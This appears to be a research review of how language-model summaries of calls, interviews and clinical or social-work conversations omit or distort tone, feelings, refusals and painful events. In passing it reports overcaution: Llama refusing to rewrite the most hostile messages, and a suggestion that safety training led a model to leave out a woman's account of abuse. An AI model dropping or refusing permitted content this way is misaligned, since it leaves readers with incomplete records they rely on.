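BlindSpot's published averages aren't enough to answer this question. They combine all five politeness labels, so they don't show how often summaries leave out the rudeness of rude turns. There is a further problem if GPT-4o labels the summary's own wording, because a sentence can report rudeness without being rude. For example, GPT-4o might label "The customer swore at the agent" impolite because of the event or "none" because of the wording, and the published prompt doesn't specify which.

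The same problem affects comparisons between models. In the appendix table, politeness coverage ranges from 44% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 78% for GPT-4o mini, while in the main table every model is between 92.9% and 96.1%. If the appendix figures are based on the summary's own wording, Claude's low score may partly reflect its style, because in the paper's sample it wrote short notes under headings, which leave little room for polite wording.

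Research on rewriting gives clearer evidence that models can remove signs of hostility. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) measures what models delete when asked to polish a message. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, removed swearing from 82% of the messages that contained it, exclamation marks from 71% and intensifiers (words that add emphasis) from 65%. Qwen3 14B removed swearing from only 26% and exclamation marks from 8%, so the amount of softening depends heavily on the model.

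The loss of swearing matters because swearing was a fairly good sign of hostility. Messages that human annotators considered more toxic were more likely to contain it (rank correlation 0.46). Llama also refused to rewrite 7.5% of the messages in the toxicity data, nearly all of them among the most hostile or explicit. If a summariser refused to summarise calls in the same way, the worst ones would have no summary.

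These results can't show how often models hide rudeness in summaries, because being asked to polish a message gives a model a reason to remove swearing that being asked to summarise a call does not. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) looks at paraphrasing, which is closer to summarising because the model should keep the meaning and isn't told to improve the tone. It reports signs that GPT models tone down sensitive content without being asked, but notes that few researchers had measured the effect.

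A user can also ask for a summary of how people treated one another. *How did we get here?* (2024) introduces this as a separate task, with human-written summaries that describe how the participants' tone and tactics changed during a conversation. Such a summary would help a supervisor who wants to know why a call went wrong, but not a colleague who only needs to know whether the customer's card still works.

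## Do summaries keep what speakers felt?

A summary can misrepresent a speaker's feelings in four ways. Suppose the customer in the invented bank call had said, "I was terrified that someone had emptied my account."

| Change | How a summary might report it |
|---|---|
| Dropped | The customer asked about her account. |
| Weakened | The customer was concerned about her account. |
| Strengthened | The customer was hysterical about her account. |
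| Reversed | The customer was relaxed about her account. |

The first two versions contain nothing false, so a check for factual errors would probably pass them.

BlindSpot measures such changes with a dimension called emotion shift, which compares the sentiment of each claim in the summary with the sentiment of the turns the claim came from. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues define six possible results: balanced (the same kind and strength of feeling), amplified, attenuated, inverted, spurious (the transcript had no feeling there) and focused (the summary reports only one of several feelings). "Attenuated" covers both dropped and weakened feelings, so a summary that calls a terrified customer "concerned" gets the same label as one that doesn't mention her fear.

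The average fidelity gap for emotion shift was 0.329. The researchers seem to compare each summary with an ideal in which every claim is labelled "balanced", much as they do for the order of events. If so, the gap is the share of claims with any other label, about one in three. Their figures for other distance measures fit this reading. But the gap gives a weakened feeling and a reversed one the same weight, and some of the changes are ordinary summary style. "The customer reported a $480 charge as fraud" would probably be labelled "attenuated", because it turns an upset customer's words into a plain statement of fact.

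BlindSpot also measures a gap for the overall mix of sentiment, and models with a smaller sentiment gap tend to have a larger emotion-shift gap. Across the 20 models, the correlation between the two, calculated from the published averages, is −0.75. GPT-4o mini had the smallest sentiment gap and the largest emotion-shift gap. It isn't clear why the two gaps differ this way, but neither is enough on its own to identify the model that best preserves feelings.

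### Complaints stay in, relief drops out

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues open their paper with a call in which the customer has mixed feelings. The summary is factually correct, but it amplifies her complaint and makes her satisfaction with the solution sound neutral. The study suggests that this is typical, since all 20 models consistently over-represented negative sentiment. To correct the summaries, the researchers later told models to include customers' positive feelings, especially satisfaction with a solution.

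In one of their sample calls, a customer complained about a product with a leak and mismatched parts. Amazon's Nova Pro reported only the customer's concerns and the agent's promises in its summary. With the corrective instruction, the same model added that the customer had been satisfied with the agent's help on another matter and had thanked him at the end. If the second summary is accurate, the first left out the customer's satisfaction and thanks.

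A summary can make a call seem more negative than it was without exaggerating anything. If 20 of a call's 100 turns are negative and 30 are only "okay" or "mm-hm", leaving out those 30 raises the negative share from 20% to 29%. Negative turns also tend to contain the reason for the call, while many positive ones are courtesies such as "great, thanks", which a summary can safely drop. Relief at a solution is worth keeping, though, because it shows a supervisor that the call ended well.

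Over-representation refers to the number of negative claims, not their strength, so a summary can contain too many complaints and still understate how upset the customer was. In the sample call about the locked account that held a customer's wages, she said she was panicking. Claude Sonnet 4's first summary called her "frustrated about the delay", and o4-mini's didn't mention her feelings.

The corrected summaries of this call differ on how she felt at the end. The o4-mini summary describes her as relieved, while Claude's mentions only panic and frustration. The instruction asked for positive feelings, so o4-mini may have inferred relief from a polite "thank you". Outsiders can't check this because the calls are private. It is also unclear how much sentiment the summaries lose overall, because the paper's two coverage figures conflict.

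### Life stories become more positive

Summaries of life stories seem to err in the opposite direction. *Whose Story Gets Told?* used 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans described their lives as chapters of a book. The participants spoke about 3,000 words on average. The interviews were too sensitive to send to an outside company, so the researchers used three small models they could run themselves: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model summarised every interview five times.

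The researchers measured feeling with word lists. One list rates words on valence (how positive they are), arousal (how excited) and dominance (how powerful). Another counts words about subjects such as family, work and leisure. If t is the transcript's score on one of these measures and s is the average score of its summaries, the change is:

change = 2 × (s − t) ÷ (|s| + |t|)

A change of 0 means the summaries score the same as the transcript. Most scores rose, and the researchers think this may be because summaries pack more meaning into fewer words. A rise in positive words is therefore weak evidence of a happier story unless the rise is larger for some people than for others.

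Three psychology researchers also read eight of the interviews in full and judged the summaries. They repeatedly commented that the models left out or glossed over serious events. The summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death, and a summary of another reported a father's murder matter-of-factly. In a third interview, a woman spoke at length about being sexually abused as a child, but the summary didn't mention it. The researchers suggest that safety training may have made the model avoid the subject. They conclude that the models framed events too positively and gave painful ones too little weight.

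In one published pair of summaries, the human-written one mentions that a woman's brothers had severe health problems and that she once felt too overwhelmed to take a job. Llama 3.1 8B's summary of the same story leaves out both. It describes a "happy and relatively simple childhood" and a career in which she became a top performer, and lists themes including gratitude, resilience and contentment. Llama's summary is much shorter than the human one, but it does mention her interest in ballroom dancing.

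The instruction may have caused some of this, because the models had to focus on how the person "finds meaning in life" and then list the person's core values. Such a summary will naturally say more about what helped someone through a death than about the death itself. The study didn't include a plain request for a summary, so it can't show how positive the summaries would have been without this instruction.

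### Differences by race and gender

In one interview, a Black participant described growing up in Black communities with few positive experiences of white people. A model summarised this as "hatred for white people". In BlindSpot's terms, the sentiment in the summary was at best amplified and probably spurious.

The change in wording also differed between groups. White men's stories gained more positive words and moved furthest towards language about competence. Black men's stories moved towards language about warmth in all three models, and gained more words about dominance in the two Llama models. Some summaries emphasised work for Black women and leisure for white women. These patterns partly match known stereotypes, but they could also reflect differences in the stories themselves, since a model may summarise some topics more positively than others.

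A second test avoids this problem. The researchers added one sentence to the prompt giving the participant's race and gender, and left the interview unchanged. All three models listed self-awareness or some form of personal growth less often as a core value of Black men. Llama 3.1 8B listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women, and Llama 3.2 3B listed perseverance less often for Black women. The test involved 240 comparisons (20 themes, four groups and three models), so chance alone would produce about 12 significant results. The finding for Black men is the most convincing because it appears in every model.

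The researchers say that many of these statistically significant shifts are small. The psychologists' ratings give some idea of size. This table shows how accurate they found the summaries, on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Model | Black participants | White participants | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.92 | 3.33 | 3.54 | 2.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.88 | 2.54 | 2.96 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.92 | 2.50 |

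Summaries of men's stories scored lower than summaries of women's for all three models, while the difference by race changed direction from one model to another. The psychologists also found more gender stereotypes in summaries about men (25 to 33%) than about women (8 to 12%), which they had not expected. They found racial stereotypes in 21% of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of Black participants' stories and in none of its summaries of white participants'.

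Only four of the eight interviews were with Black participants, and two or three psychologists rated each interview. The 21% probably comes from just two "yes" answers, one from a pair of raters and one from a group of three. The ratings confirm that stereotypes occur but can't show how common they are.

### Does each kind of conversation get its usual story?

The findings on calls and life stories conflict less than they seem to. BlindSpot, the call study, counts how many claims are negative, while the life-story study looks at word choice and readers' impressions. BlindSpot also used plain requests for a summary and mostly larger models.

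Another possible explanation is that models fit each conversation to the usual story of its genre. Service calls are usually about a problem and life stories about overcoming difficulties, which would explain why summaries keep a customer's complaint but not their relief, and a narrator's resilience but not their grief. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues' description of "problem-focused narratives" fits this idea, as does the fact that resilience, family and personal growth were the most common core values in the life-story summaries.

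But some of the life-story summaries don't fit this pattern. One man described early success at school and then an addiction connected to his family. A model summarised his whole life as revolving around addiction, which is bleaker than his own account.

In a rough test of this, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 broadcast news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, two small Llama models and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, all long superseded. GPT-4o mini then classified each source text and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The table shows the range across the four models.

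| Change from source to summary | News interviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to neutral | 8.9–13.1% | 2.8–6.9% |
| Neutral to negative | 7.3–8.6% | 0.5–0.8% |
| Positive to neutral | 1.9–2.4% | 6.2–21.2% |
| Neutral to positive | 2.0–2.9% | 1.6–2.6% |
| Negative to positive | 0.1–0.7% | 1.4–2.2% |
| Positive to negative | 0–0.1% | 0.2–1.8% |

For all four models, summaries of news interviews were slightly less negative overall than the interviews themselves, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models turned every interview into bad news. In reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, perhaps partly because most Amazon reviews are positive. The results suggest a general shift towards neutral more than a different change in each genre. However, some of the changes may be classification errors, since GPT-4o mini could easily label a borderline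 text neutral and its summary negative.

Complete reversals of sentiment were rare, especially in interviews. Irony could cause them. *Reflecting on LLM Support in Reflexive Thematic Analysis* reports that a model misunderstood an ironic sentence when it summarised an interview.

None of these studies tested the genre explanation directly. A researcher could give a model the same transcript twice, once described as a complaint call and once as part of a life-story interview, and compare the feelings reported in the two summaries. Another test could use calls that take an unusual course, such as one where the customer starts out happy and ends up furious. A model that follows the usual story of a service call might still report that the agent solved the problem.

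### Strong feelings become milder

Studies of therapy and health interviews also suggest that summaries lose the strength of a feeling more easily than its general type. *Mitigating Semantic Drift* (Kumar, Rajawat and Ntoutsi, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on demonstrations of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a client's own reasons to change. Experts rated the sessions from 1 to 5 on empathy, collaboration and four other qualities. The models summarised 34 sessions and then rated the summaries on the same scale. Ratings of Gemini's summaries differed most from the experts', and the researchers found these summaries too brief to convey the intensity of the emotions.

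In one example of a badly conducted session, a patient with a sore throat worries about infecting the children and losing a job. The doctor calls this "a little bit of grand staging", and the patient leaves to avoid saying something regrettable. Gemini's summary describes the patient as feeling "unheard, misunderstood, and unsupported", which replaces the patient's anger with hurt. It also says the doctor gave no clear direction, although the doctor recommended paracetamol and fluids four times.

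The models organised their accounts around the six qualities and mostly assessed the doctor, so the example is not an ordinary summary. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that using language models both to write and to rate the summaries may have biased the results. ChatGPT did the rating in the published comparison, and its own summaries scored best.

A summary can name a feeling correctly and still leave out how serious it was. *Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses* (Pechilis, Getahun and colleagues, 2026) compares human and GPT-4o analyses of interviews with 17 Ugandan women recovering from surgery for fistula, a childbirth injury that causes incontinence. GPT-4o reported shame, despair and loneliness under the heading "emotional distress". The human analysis had more specific headings, including "self-hatred".

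GPT-4o also quoted a woman who had been told she would never heal and was meant to die, but it left out her next sentence, in which she said she had thought about suicide. GPT-4o had first analysed each interview separately and then condensed the 17 results into one, so it could have lost such details at either step. The human researchers knew which analysis was which when they compared them. This could have influenced their judgement of depth, but it could not have caused the omission.

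Meetings are harder to assess because feelings change often. *Dialogue Summarization with Emotion Dynamics Using Topic- and Participant-Centric Decomposition* (Xiang, Neerincx and Tan, 2026) tested whether summaries preserved the sequence of each speaker's emotions, using 26 four-person meetings and 150 emotional two-person dialogues. A model extracted each speaker's emotions from the summary, and software counted the changes needed to turn that sequence into the one in the conversation. The score is 1 minus the ratio of this count to the length of the longer sequence, so a perfect match scores 1.

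Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.065 for meetings and 0.214 for the two-person dialogues when it had only the transcript and no instruction about emotions. These scores are low largely because summaries are short, and no reader would want every change of emotion listed. The average meeting participant changed emotion about 20 times, mostly between neutral and happy, so a summary that correctly named two of the resulting 21 states would score only 0.10.

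When Xiang and colleagues gave the model emotion labels for each turn and told it to preserve them, the emotion scores rose to 0.106 and 0.286, while the content score fell slightly. A test of how much information a summary contains may therefore be a poor measure of whether it conveys what people felt.

### Feelings that don't belong in the summary

Some emotional content should be left out. A doctor reading a psychiatrist's note needs to know that the patient cried, but not what the psychiatrist said to console her. For *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (2026), Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues interviewed eight psychiatrists in Dubai who had tried software that writes a clinical note from a recorded consultation. Actors played the patients. The psychiatrists approved of the software leaving out their jokes and words of comfort.

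Professions may differ in how much they want a summary to keep. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, psychologists rated AI-written notes lower for succinctness than physicians did. The researchers suggest that psychologists care more about personal context and narrative detail, which a concise note can lose. But the sample was small, and a low rating for succinctness could also mean that the notes were too long.

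Psychiatrists need an accurate record of the patient's feelings because mood is part of the diagnosis. One of the psychiatrists in Dubai reported that the software had described a patient as "euphoric" when the patient was not. One of the actors was playing a manic episode, which typically involves euphoria, but Bokhari and colleagues don't say whether the error came from that consultation. If it did, the software may have recorded what manic patients usually feel instead of what this one showed.

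## Why do models drop these things?

The model's summary of the invented bank call leaves out the customer's refusal of the $200. The summary may have been too short to include it, or the model may have made little use of the middle of the transcript. It may also have learned to treat refusals as unimportant, or kept to the basics because nobody told it who would read the summary. In a real call, speech recognition software could have garbled the refusal before the model received it. Several of these causes can act at once, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

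### Shorter summaries

Among the 20 models that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested, those that compressed calls more had larger fidelity gaps (correlation 0.72) and lower coverage (−0.62). This is weak evidence that compression causes the bias. The models come from only six developers, and models from one developer tend to resemble each other, so there are fewer than 20 independent cases. They also differ in size, training and style, any of which could affect both a summary's length and content.

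The result depends largely on the two Gemini models, which wrote by far the shortest summaries. Without them, the correlation with the gap, calculated from the published averages, falls to 0.31, and the correlation with coverage falls to about zero. Some of Gemini's summaries may also have stopped early or failed in another way, which would make them both shorter and less representative. GPT-4o's quality scores for Gemini's summaries averaged about 3.9 out of 5, with a standard deviation of nearly 1.6, which would fit a fifth to a quarter of them scoring 1 and the rest scoring close to 5.

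Llama 3.2 1B is an exception in the other direction. It wrote the longest summaries, about an eleventh of the transcript's length. Based on the trend among the other 19 models, its gap should have been about 0.25, but it was 0.272, slightly worse than average, and its coverage was also below average. It had the lowest quality score, so it probably filled much of the extra space with errors or repetition. Leaving this model out raises the correlation with the gap from 0.72 to 0.85.

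*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* compares summaries of different lengths that the same model wrote of the same text. When the texts were medical trial reports, the 10-word summaries still included what the study was about and which condition it treated. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. A tight limit therefore causes omissions, but the model still selects what to omit. Models also differ in how much they include at the same length. At 200 words, GPT-4o's summaries contained 81% of the information the researchers looked for, and Llama 3.1's contained 71%.

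Zhou and colleagues provide further evidence that selection matters as well as length. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, included 72% of the key facts, compared with 60% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. For meetings, the figures were 54% and 34%. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because a larger share of R1's sentences contained a key fact (83% compared with 76%). Two other pairs of large models showed the same pattern. The bank summary also had room for "she refused it", but the model reported her thanks instead.

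### How the architecture favours some positions

Models may also use some parts of a transcript more than others because of how they process text. Nearly all of them are transformers, which work roughly like this:

1. The model represents each token as a list of numbers.
2. In each of its layers, it updates every token's list by mixing in the lists of other tokens. Researchers call the weights in this mix attention, and they add up to 1.
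3. A rule called causal masking restricts the mix to the token itself and the tokens before it. The model learns by predicting the next token, so it must not use tokens that come later.
4. After the last layer, the model uses the list for the most recent token to predict the next token of the summary.

Because of causal masking, the first word of a call can affect how the model represents every later word, while the last word can affect only what follows the call. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) explains that this gives earlier words more opportunities to influence the result. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) says researchers long paid little attention to this effect because the mask seemed inconsequential.

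Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the advantage of early tokens grows with the number of layers. They considered a model that consists only of attention layers and made some assumptions about its weights. After t layers, the influence of the token in position j is at most

C × (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. For every token except the first, this limit shrinks towards zero as the number of layers grows.

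To see how this happens, suppose the input has four tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. The table shows how much each token contributes to the last token's list, which the model uses for its prediction.

| Token | One layer | Three layers | Three layers, each keeping half of the old list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 72% | 38% |
| Second | 25% | 20% | 22% |
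| Third | 25% | 6% | 16% |
| Fourth | 25% | 2% | 24% |

Real models don't rely on the first token this heavily, partly because each layer adds its result to the existing list instead of replacing it. If each layer keeps half of the old list, the fourth token recovers most of its influence and the third contributes least. Researchers have found this U-shaped pattern in tests with long inputs.

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) extended the theory in this way, but measured how much of the old list each layer of a real model keeps. They also included position encoding, which gives the model information about how far apart tokens are. One common method, ALiBi, lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance from the current token, so recent tokens get more weight.

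The researchers compared the theory's predictions with the influence of each token in ten open models, including versions of Qwen2.5 and BLOOM. The average difference was 0.09, on a scale where 0 means identical patterns and 1 means all the influence is at opposite ends of the text. The attention-only theory had an average difference of 0.62.

However, the main tests used texts of only 256 tokens, about a twentieth of the length of the average call in BlindSpot. Influence on the next token also differs from inclusion in a summary, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to performance on real tasks for future work. When a model writes a summary, the most recent tokens are the ones it has just written, so some of the advantage of being recent may go to them rather than to the end of the call.

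Training also affects which parts of the input a model recalls. In *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which shares its main title with the 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. Models that had to repeat the whole list usually started from the beginning, while models that had to repeat only the last few words did better on later words. Two GPT-2 models trained on both tasks did worst on the middle of the list. Llama 3.2 1B recalled nearly everything after the same training, but tended to start from either end. T5, an older design that reads its input in both directions, showed no bias towards the beginning, which suggests that this bias depends partly on causal processing.

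More training on long texts can reduce the problem. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports a test in which the model Hunyuan-A13B had to find a piece of information in a long text. At first, the model did worst when the information was 30 to 80% of the way through, but this weakness shrank substantially as training continued.

The architecture is therefore a plausible cause of position bias, but it doesn't make the bias inevitable. In the parliamentary debates, GPT-5 represented speakers in the middle much better than Claude Sonnet 4 did. Position also can't explain why the bank summary includes the offer from turn 5 but not the refusal from turn 6.

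### What models treat as important

Omissions like this one suggest that models favour some kinds of content. They probably learn how to summarise from human-written summaries and from people's ratings of their output. If those writers and raters favour problems, facts and outcomes in a neutral third-person style, a model will learn to turn "I want it cancelled right now" into "the customer asked to cancel her card". This would explain both the loss of tone and the emphasis on problems that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found. It remains a hypothesis because their study examined only what models wrote, not what they learned from.

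There is better evidence that models have consistent priorities, wherever those priorities come from. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, each model summarised every text five times at each length and selected much the same information each time. Models from different developers agreed about as often as models from the same developer, which suggests a common cause, such as similar training data. Only 26% of the medical trial reports covered side effects, but the summaries of those reports mentioned them fairly consistently, so the models were not simply keeping the most common subjects.

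The researchers also asked 18 experts, including physicians and astronomers, to rate the importance of each kind of information from 1 to 5. Their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.24 with the models' selections. Physicians gave statistical results a 5, but the priority of these results in the summaries was 2.5 on the same scale. Astronomers gave a study's broader context a 2.4, but its priority in the summaries was 4.6. For meetings, the experts agreed fairly well with one another (0.60) but still not with the models. However, people may select different information when they write a summary than when they rate importance.

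Asking a model why it left something out is unlikely to help. When the researchers asked models to rate the same kinds of information, the ratings had an average correlation of only 0.33 with what the models included in their summaries.

### Do people leave out the same things?

Some omissions may be typical of summaries whoever writes them. Researchers can check this by comparing human and model summaries of the same conversations, as *Beyond Transcripts* does for 13 everyday phone calls of about five minutes. People and models followed the same guidelines, and the researchers asked the models to match the length of the human summaries. For each call, a language model then listed the key facts from all the summaries and checked how many each summary contained.

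| Summariser | Share of key facts included |
|---|---|
| People working from the transcript | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30% |

Because the list came from the summaries, it couldn't include anything that every summariser had left out.

For documents, Liu and colleagues found that human summaries were more informative than the models', so the result may depend on the type of text and how carefully people write. They also found that the models used a less varied vocabulary, which could make it harder to convey tone. *Attention Flows* (2026) compares models' summaries of novels with those on Wikipedia and finds that the two differ in how much attention they give to each part of the story. A model's summary can therefore include plenty of facts but different ones from a human writer's.

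In the car salesman experiment by Roman and colleagues, people's summaries usually mentioned rudeness but seldom politeness. So it is normal for a summary to leave out "please", but a model that leaves out rudeness differs from what people usually do. None of these studies compares how often people and models leave out refusals or urgency, which we would need to know to assess the bank call.

### A request that names no reader

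Mayilvaghanan and colleagues gave the models short prompts that didn't say who would read the summary or why. Kryściński and colleagues found that even people agree less on what matters when they don't know what questions the summary has to answer.

Models can include more when the request is more specific. When GPT-4.1 was given a list of what earlier summaries had left out, it covered 2.5 percentage points more of the label types at almost the same length, so it was already able to include this content. But the instruction named many of the labels that BlindSpot measures, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the request only described the reader. A researcher could test this by asking for one summary of the bank call "for the next agent on the case" and another "for an analyst who sorts calls by problem", then checking which mentions the refusal.

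A vague request leaves the model to choose what to keep, but that doesn't explain why models from different developers make similar choices.

### What transcription removes

Speech recognition can remove information before the model receives it. The transcripts in BlindSpot had a word error rate of 11.2%. If four tokens correspond to about three words, an average call has around 3,800 words and more than 400 errors. Most are probably harmless, but one wrong word can turn "I don't want the refund" into "I do want the refund". Mayilvaghanan and colleagues point out that errors can make a repeated statement look like a contradiction. The model may then leave the statement out or choose the wrong version.

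These errors can't directly explain most of the bias that BlindSpot found. GPT-4o labelled the same transcripts that the models summarised, so anything lost in speech recognition was missing from both the labels and the summaries. The scores therefore measure what disappears after transcription, and the total loss from the spoken call is probably larger. Errors could still have an indirect effect if models tend to skip garbled passages or describe them vaguely, as GPT-4o did with the machine-translated phone calls that Sung and colleagues tested.

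Transcripts also lack tone of voice, so "That's fine" reads the same whether the speaker agrees or is annoyed. In *Beyond Transcripts*, people wrote a summary from an accurate transcript, then listened to the recording and revised it. They changed only about 1% of the words. People who worked from the recording alone wrote much shorter summaries, which contained 19% of the key facts, half as many as summaries based on the transcript.

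Hearing the call therefore had little effect on which facts people included. It may have had more effect on how they described the speakers, but the researchers didn't measure this separately. Adding a single word, such as "reluctantly" in "she reluctantly agreed", could change how a reader understands the whole call.

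## What happens to people who rely on these summaries?

A bank employee who relies on the summary of the invented call might later refund only $280 of the $480, because the summary doesn't mention that the customer refused the $200. Nobody has measured how often a call summary leads to a mistake like this. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues list the damage they expect from each of their 15 kinds of bias, but say they did not evaluate harm, effects on users or other real-world consequences. The table gives some examples of the damage they expect.

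| What the summary omits or distorts | Damage the researchers expect |
|---|---|
| A short remark such as "Yes, cancel my service" | The company misses the customer's decision and fails an audit |
| The fact that a solution was only partial | Too many problems appear to have been solved on the first call |
| A case number or callback number | The next agent needs more time |
| An agent's required statements or other key actions | Supervisors assess and coach the agent from an incomplete record |
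| Strong frustration | The company overlooks a customer who is about to leave |

These expectations are plausible conjectures. Most of the evidence from actual use concerns medicine and social work, where professionals use AI scribes, software that records conversations and drafts notes. Even there, researchers have mostly counted errors or asked staff about them, and have seldom followed what happened to the patient or client.

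### Why readers miss omissions

A reader can find an omission only by reading the whole transcript, because the summary contains no statement to check. The average call in BlindSpot has about 3,800 words, which take about 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, while the summary takes less than one minute. An employee who checked every call this way would save little time by having summaries.

People who took part in the conversation can check the summary from memory, but they may still miss errors. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, point out that doctors usually review an AI-written note after the consultation, sometimes late in the day and after several similar patients. They argue that an obvious invention is easier to spot than an omission or a slight change of meaning. If the doctor misses the problem, it passes to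 colleagues and administrative staff who were not in the room and are even less likely to notice it.

Readers may also draw conclusions from what a summary doesn't mention. *MDEF-AI*, a theoretical paper on software that helps doctors make decisions, proposes the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient is safe. Similarly, a colleague who sees no refusal in the file on the bank call may conclude that the customer didn't refuse anything.

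The experimental evidence that omissions are harder to catch than factual mistakes is weaker than the argument for that claim. In the earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors overlooked most errors but caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. The messages were short, so the result may not hold for summaries of long conversations.

Doctors who use AI summaries of patient records notice some omissions. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* analyses 147 comments by ten physicians. Most of the feedback was positive, but when the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information. This could mean that omissions are more common, easier to notice or both. The comments can't show how many omissions the physicians overlooked.

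Experts can also fail to correct an error in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

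The experiment tested short suggestions about images, not summaries, and its error rate was deliberately high. The review suggests that fluent, confident text may make people even more likely to accept a mistake, but reports finding no study that tested this directly. The radiologists could also check each suggestion against the mammogram, whereas someone who reads a call summary usually has only the summary.

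Summaries may also reduce the effort readers make to learn more. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* describes experiments in which people researched a subject and then wrote advice about it. Those who used AI summaries spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things, and wrote less original advice than those who used web links. The experiments covered general topics such as healthy living, so they don't show whether people would check a meeting summary they had doubts about.

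### Errors in clinical notes

Doctors who use AI scribes find errors regularly. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports a survey of UK general practitioners, 141 of whom were using such software. Of these users, 44% found errors in 10 to 30% of the documentation. While 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, 16% said they corrected 10% or less.

The survey doesn't show whether doctors who made few corrections had better notes or read them less carefully. It also counts only errors that doctors noticed, and its published percentages combine omissions with other mistakes. About half of the users (52%) considered the errors insignificant or minor, with no effect on patient care.

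Of the users, 38% reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% reported more for patients with complex histories. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of AI and human scribes in 710 emergency visits that fits the first finding. The AI's notes were comparable in quality to the human scribes' notes for adults, but worse for children. This may be because a parent usually speaks during a child's visit too, so the software has to follow one more person, but the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

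When researchers check notes against a source, the error rates depend on what they count. Bokhari and colleagues cite an evaluation of nearly 13,000 sentences, in which clinicians found omissions at a rate of 3.5% and inventions at 1.5%. A per-sentence rate can make omissions sound rarer than they are for someone reading a whole note. If each sentence in a 20-sentence note independently had a 3.5% chance of an omission, about half of such notes would have at least one.

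*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compares six scribes for primary care and reports at least one omission for each, although it rates three as excellent and the other three as good at writing medical notes. A note can therefore be good overall and still lack something the doctor needs.

An omission can harm a patient, depending on what is missing and whether anyone can recover it. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examines summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded, of 100 emergency visits. The models left out clinically relevant information, but reviewers judged that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. A few errors could still be dangerous despite the low average, and the reviewers estimated possible harm instead of observing what happened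 to patients. The models also worked from doctors' notes, which had already condensed the conversation.

A 2026 review, *For the record*, concludes that omissions and inventions in AI-drafted notes can be serious enough to change a patient's treatment. Yet researchers seldom examine that risk. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, and only one of them analysed risks to patient safety.

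Notes that doctors write themselves are rarely complete either. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* states that omissions are particularly common in existing intensive-care documentation. A hospital that wants to know whether AI scribes make care less safe therefore needs to compare both kinds of note with a recording of the same consultation. A doctor who no longer types during a consultation may also miss less of what the patient says, and a count of omissions would not measure that benefit.

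### Social work and care records

British public bodies are introducing similar tools for many kinds of conversation. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) lists government projects including Justice Transcribe, Minute (a tool for local authorities) and a system for hospital discharge summaries. Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that later studied how social workers use AI transcription.

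For that study, researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers from 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises people on social care. Many staff welcomed the tools. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* reports that they saved time on administration and saw benefits for their relationships with clients and their work-life balance.

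Social workers interviewed for the study took full responsibility for the tools, but their views of the tools' accuracy and of what human review involved "vary significantly", according to a finding quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. The researchers warned that the tools create new ways for official records to misrepresent people's experiences. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that they also described councils' evaluations of the tools as "limited and light-touch".

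This is good evidence of how staff use the tools, but it doesn't give an omission rate, because interviews can't establish what a note left out. The sample also doesn't include the people the notes describe. A mother might think the most important thing she said in an assessment was why her child missed school, but the social worker who approves the note might not notice that her explanation is missing. The omission could matter a great deal if the council later uses that record to decide what support the family gets. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, likewise describes serious consequences as possible if staff don't review the output properly.

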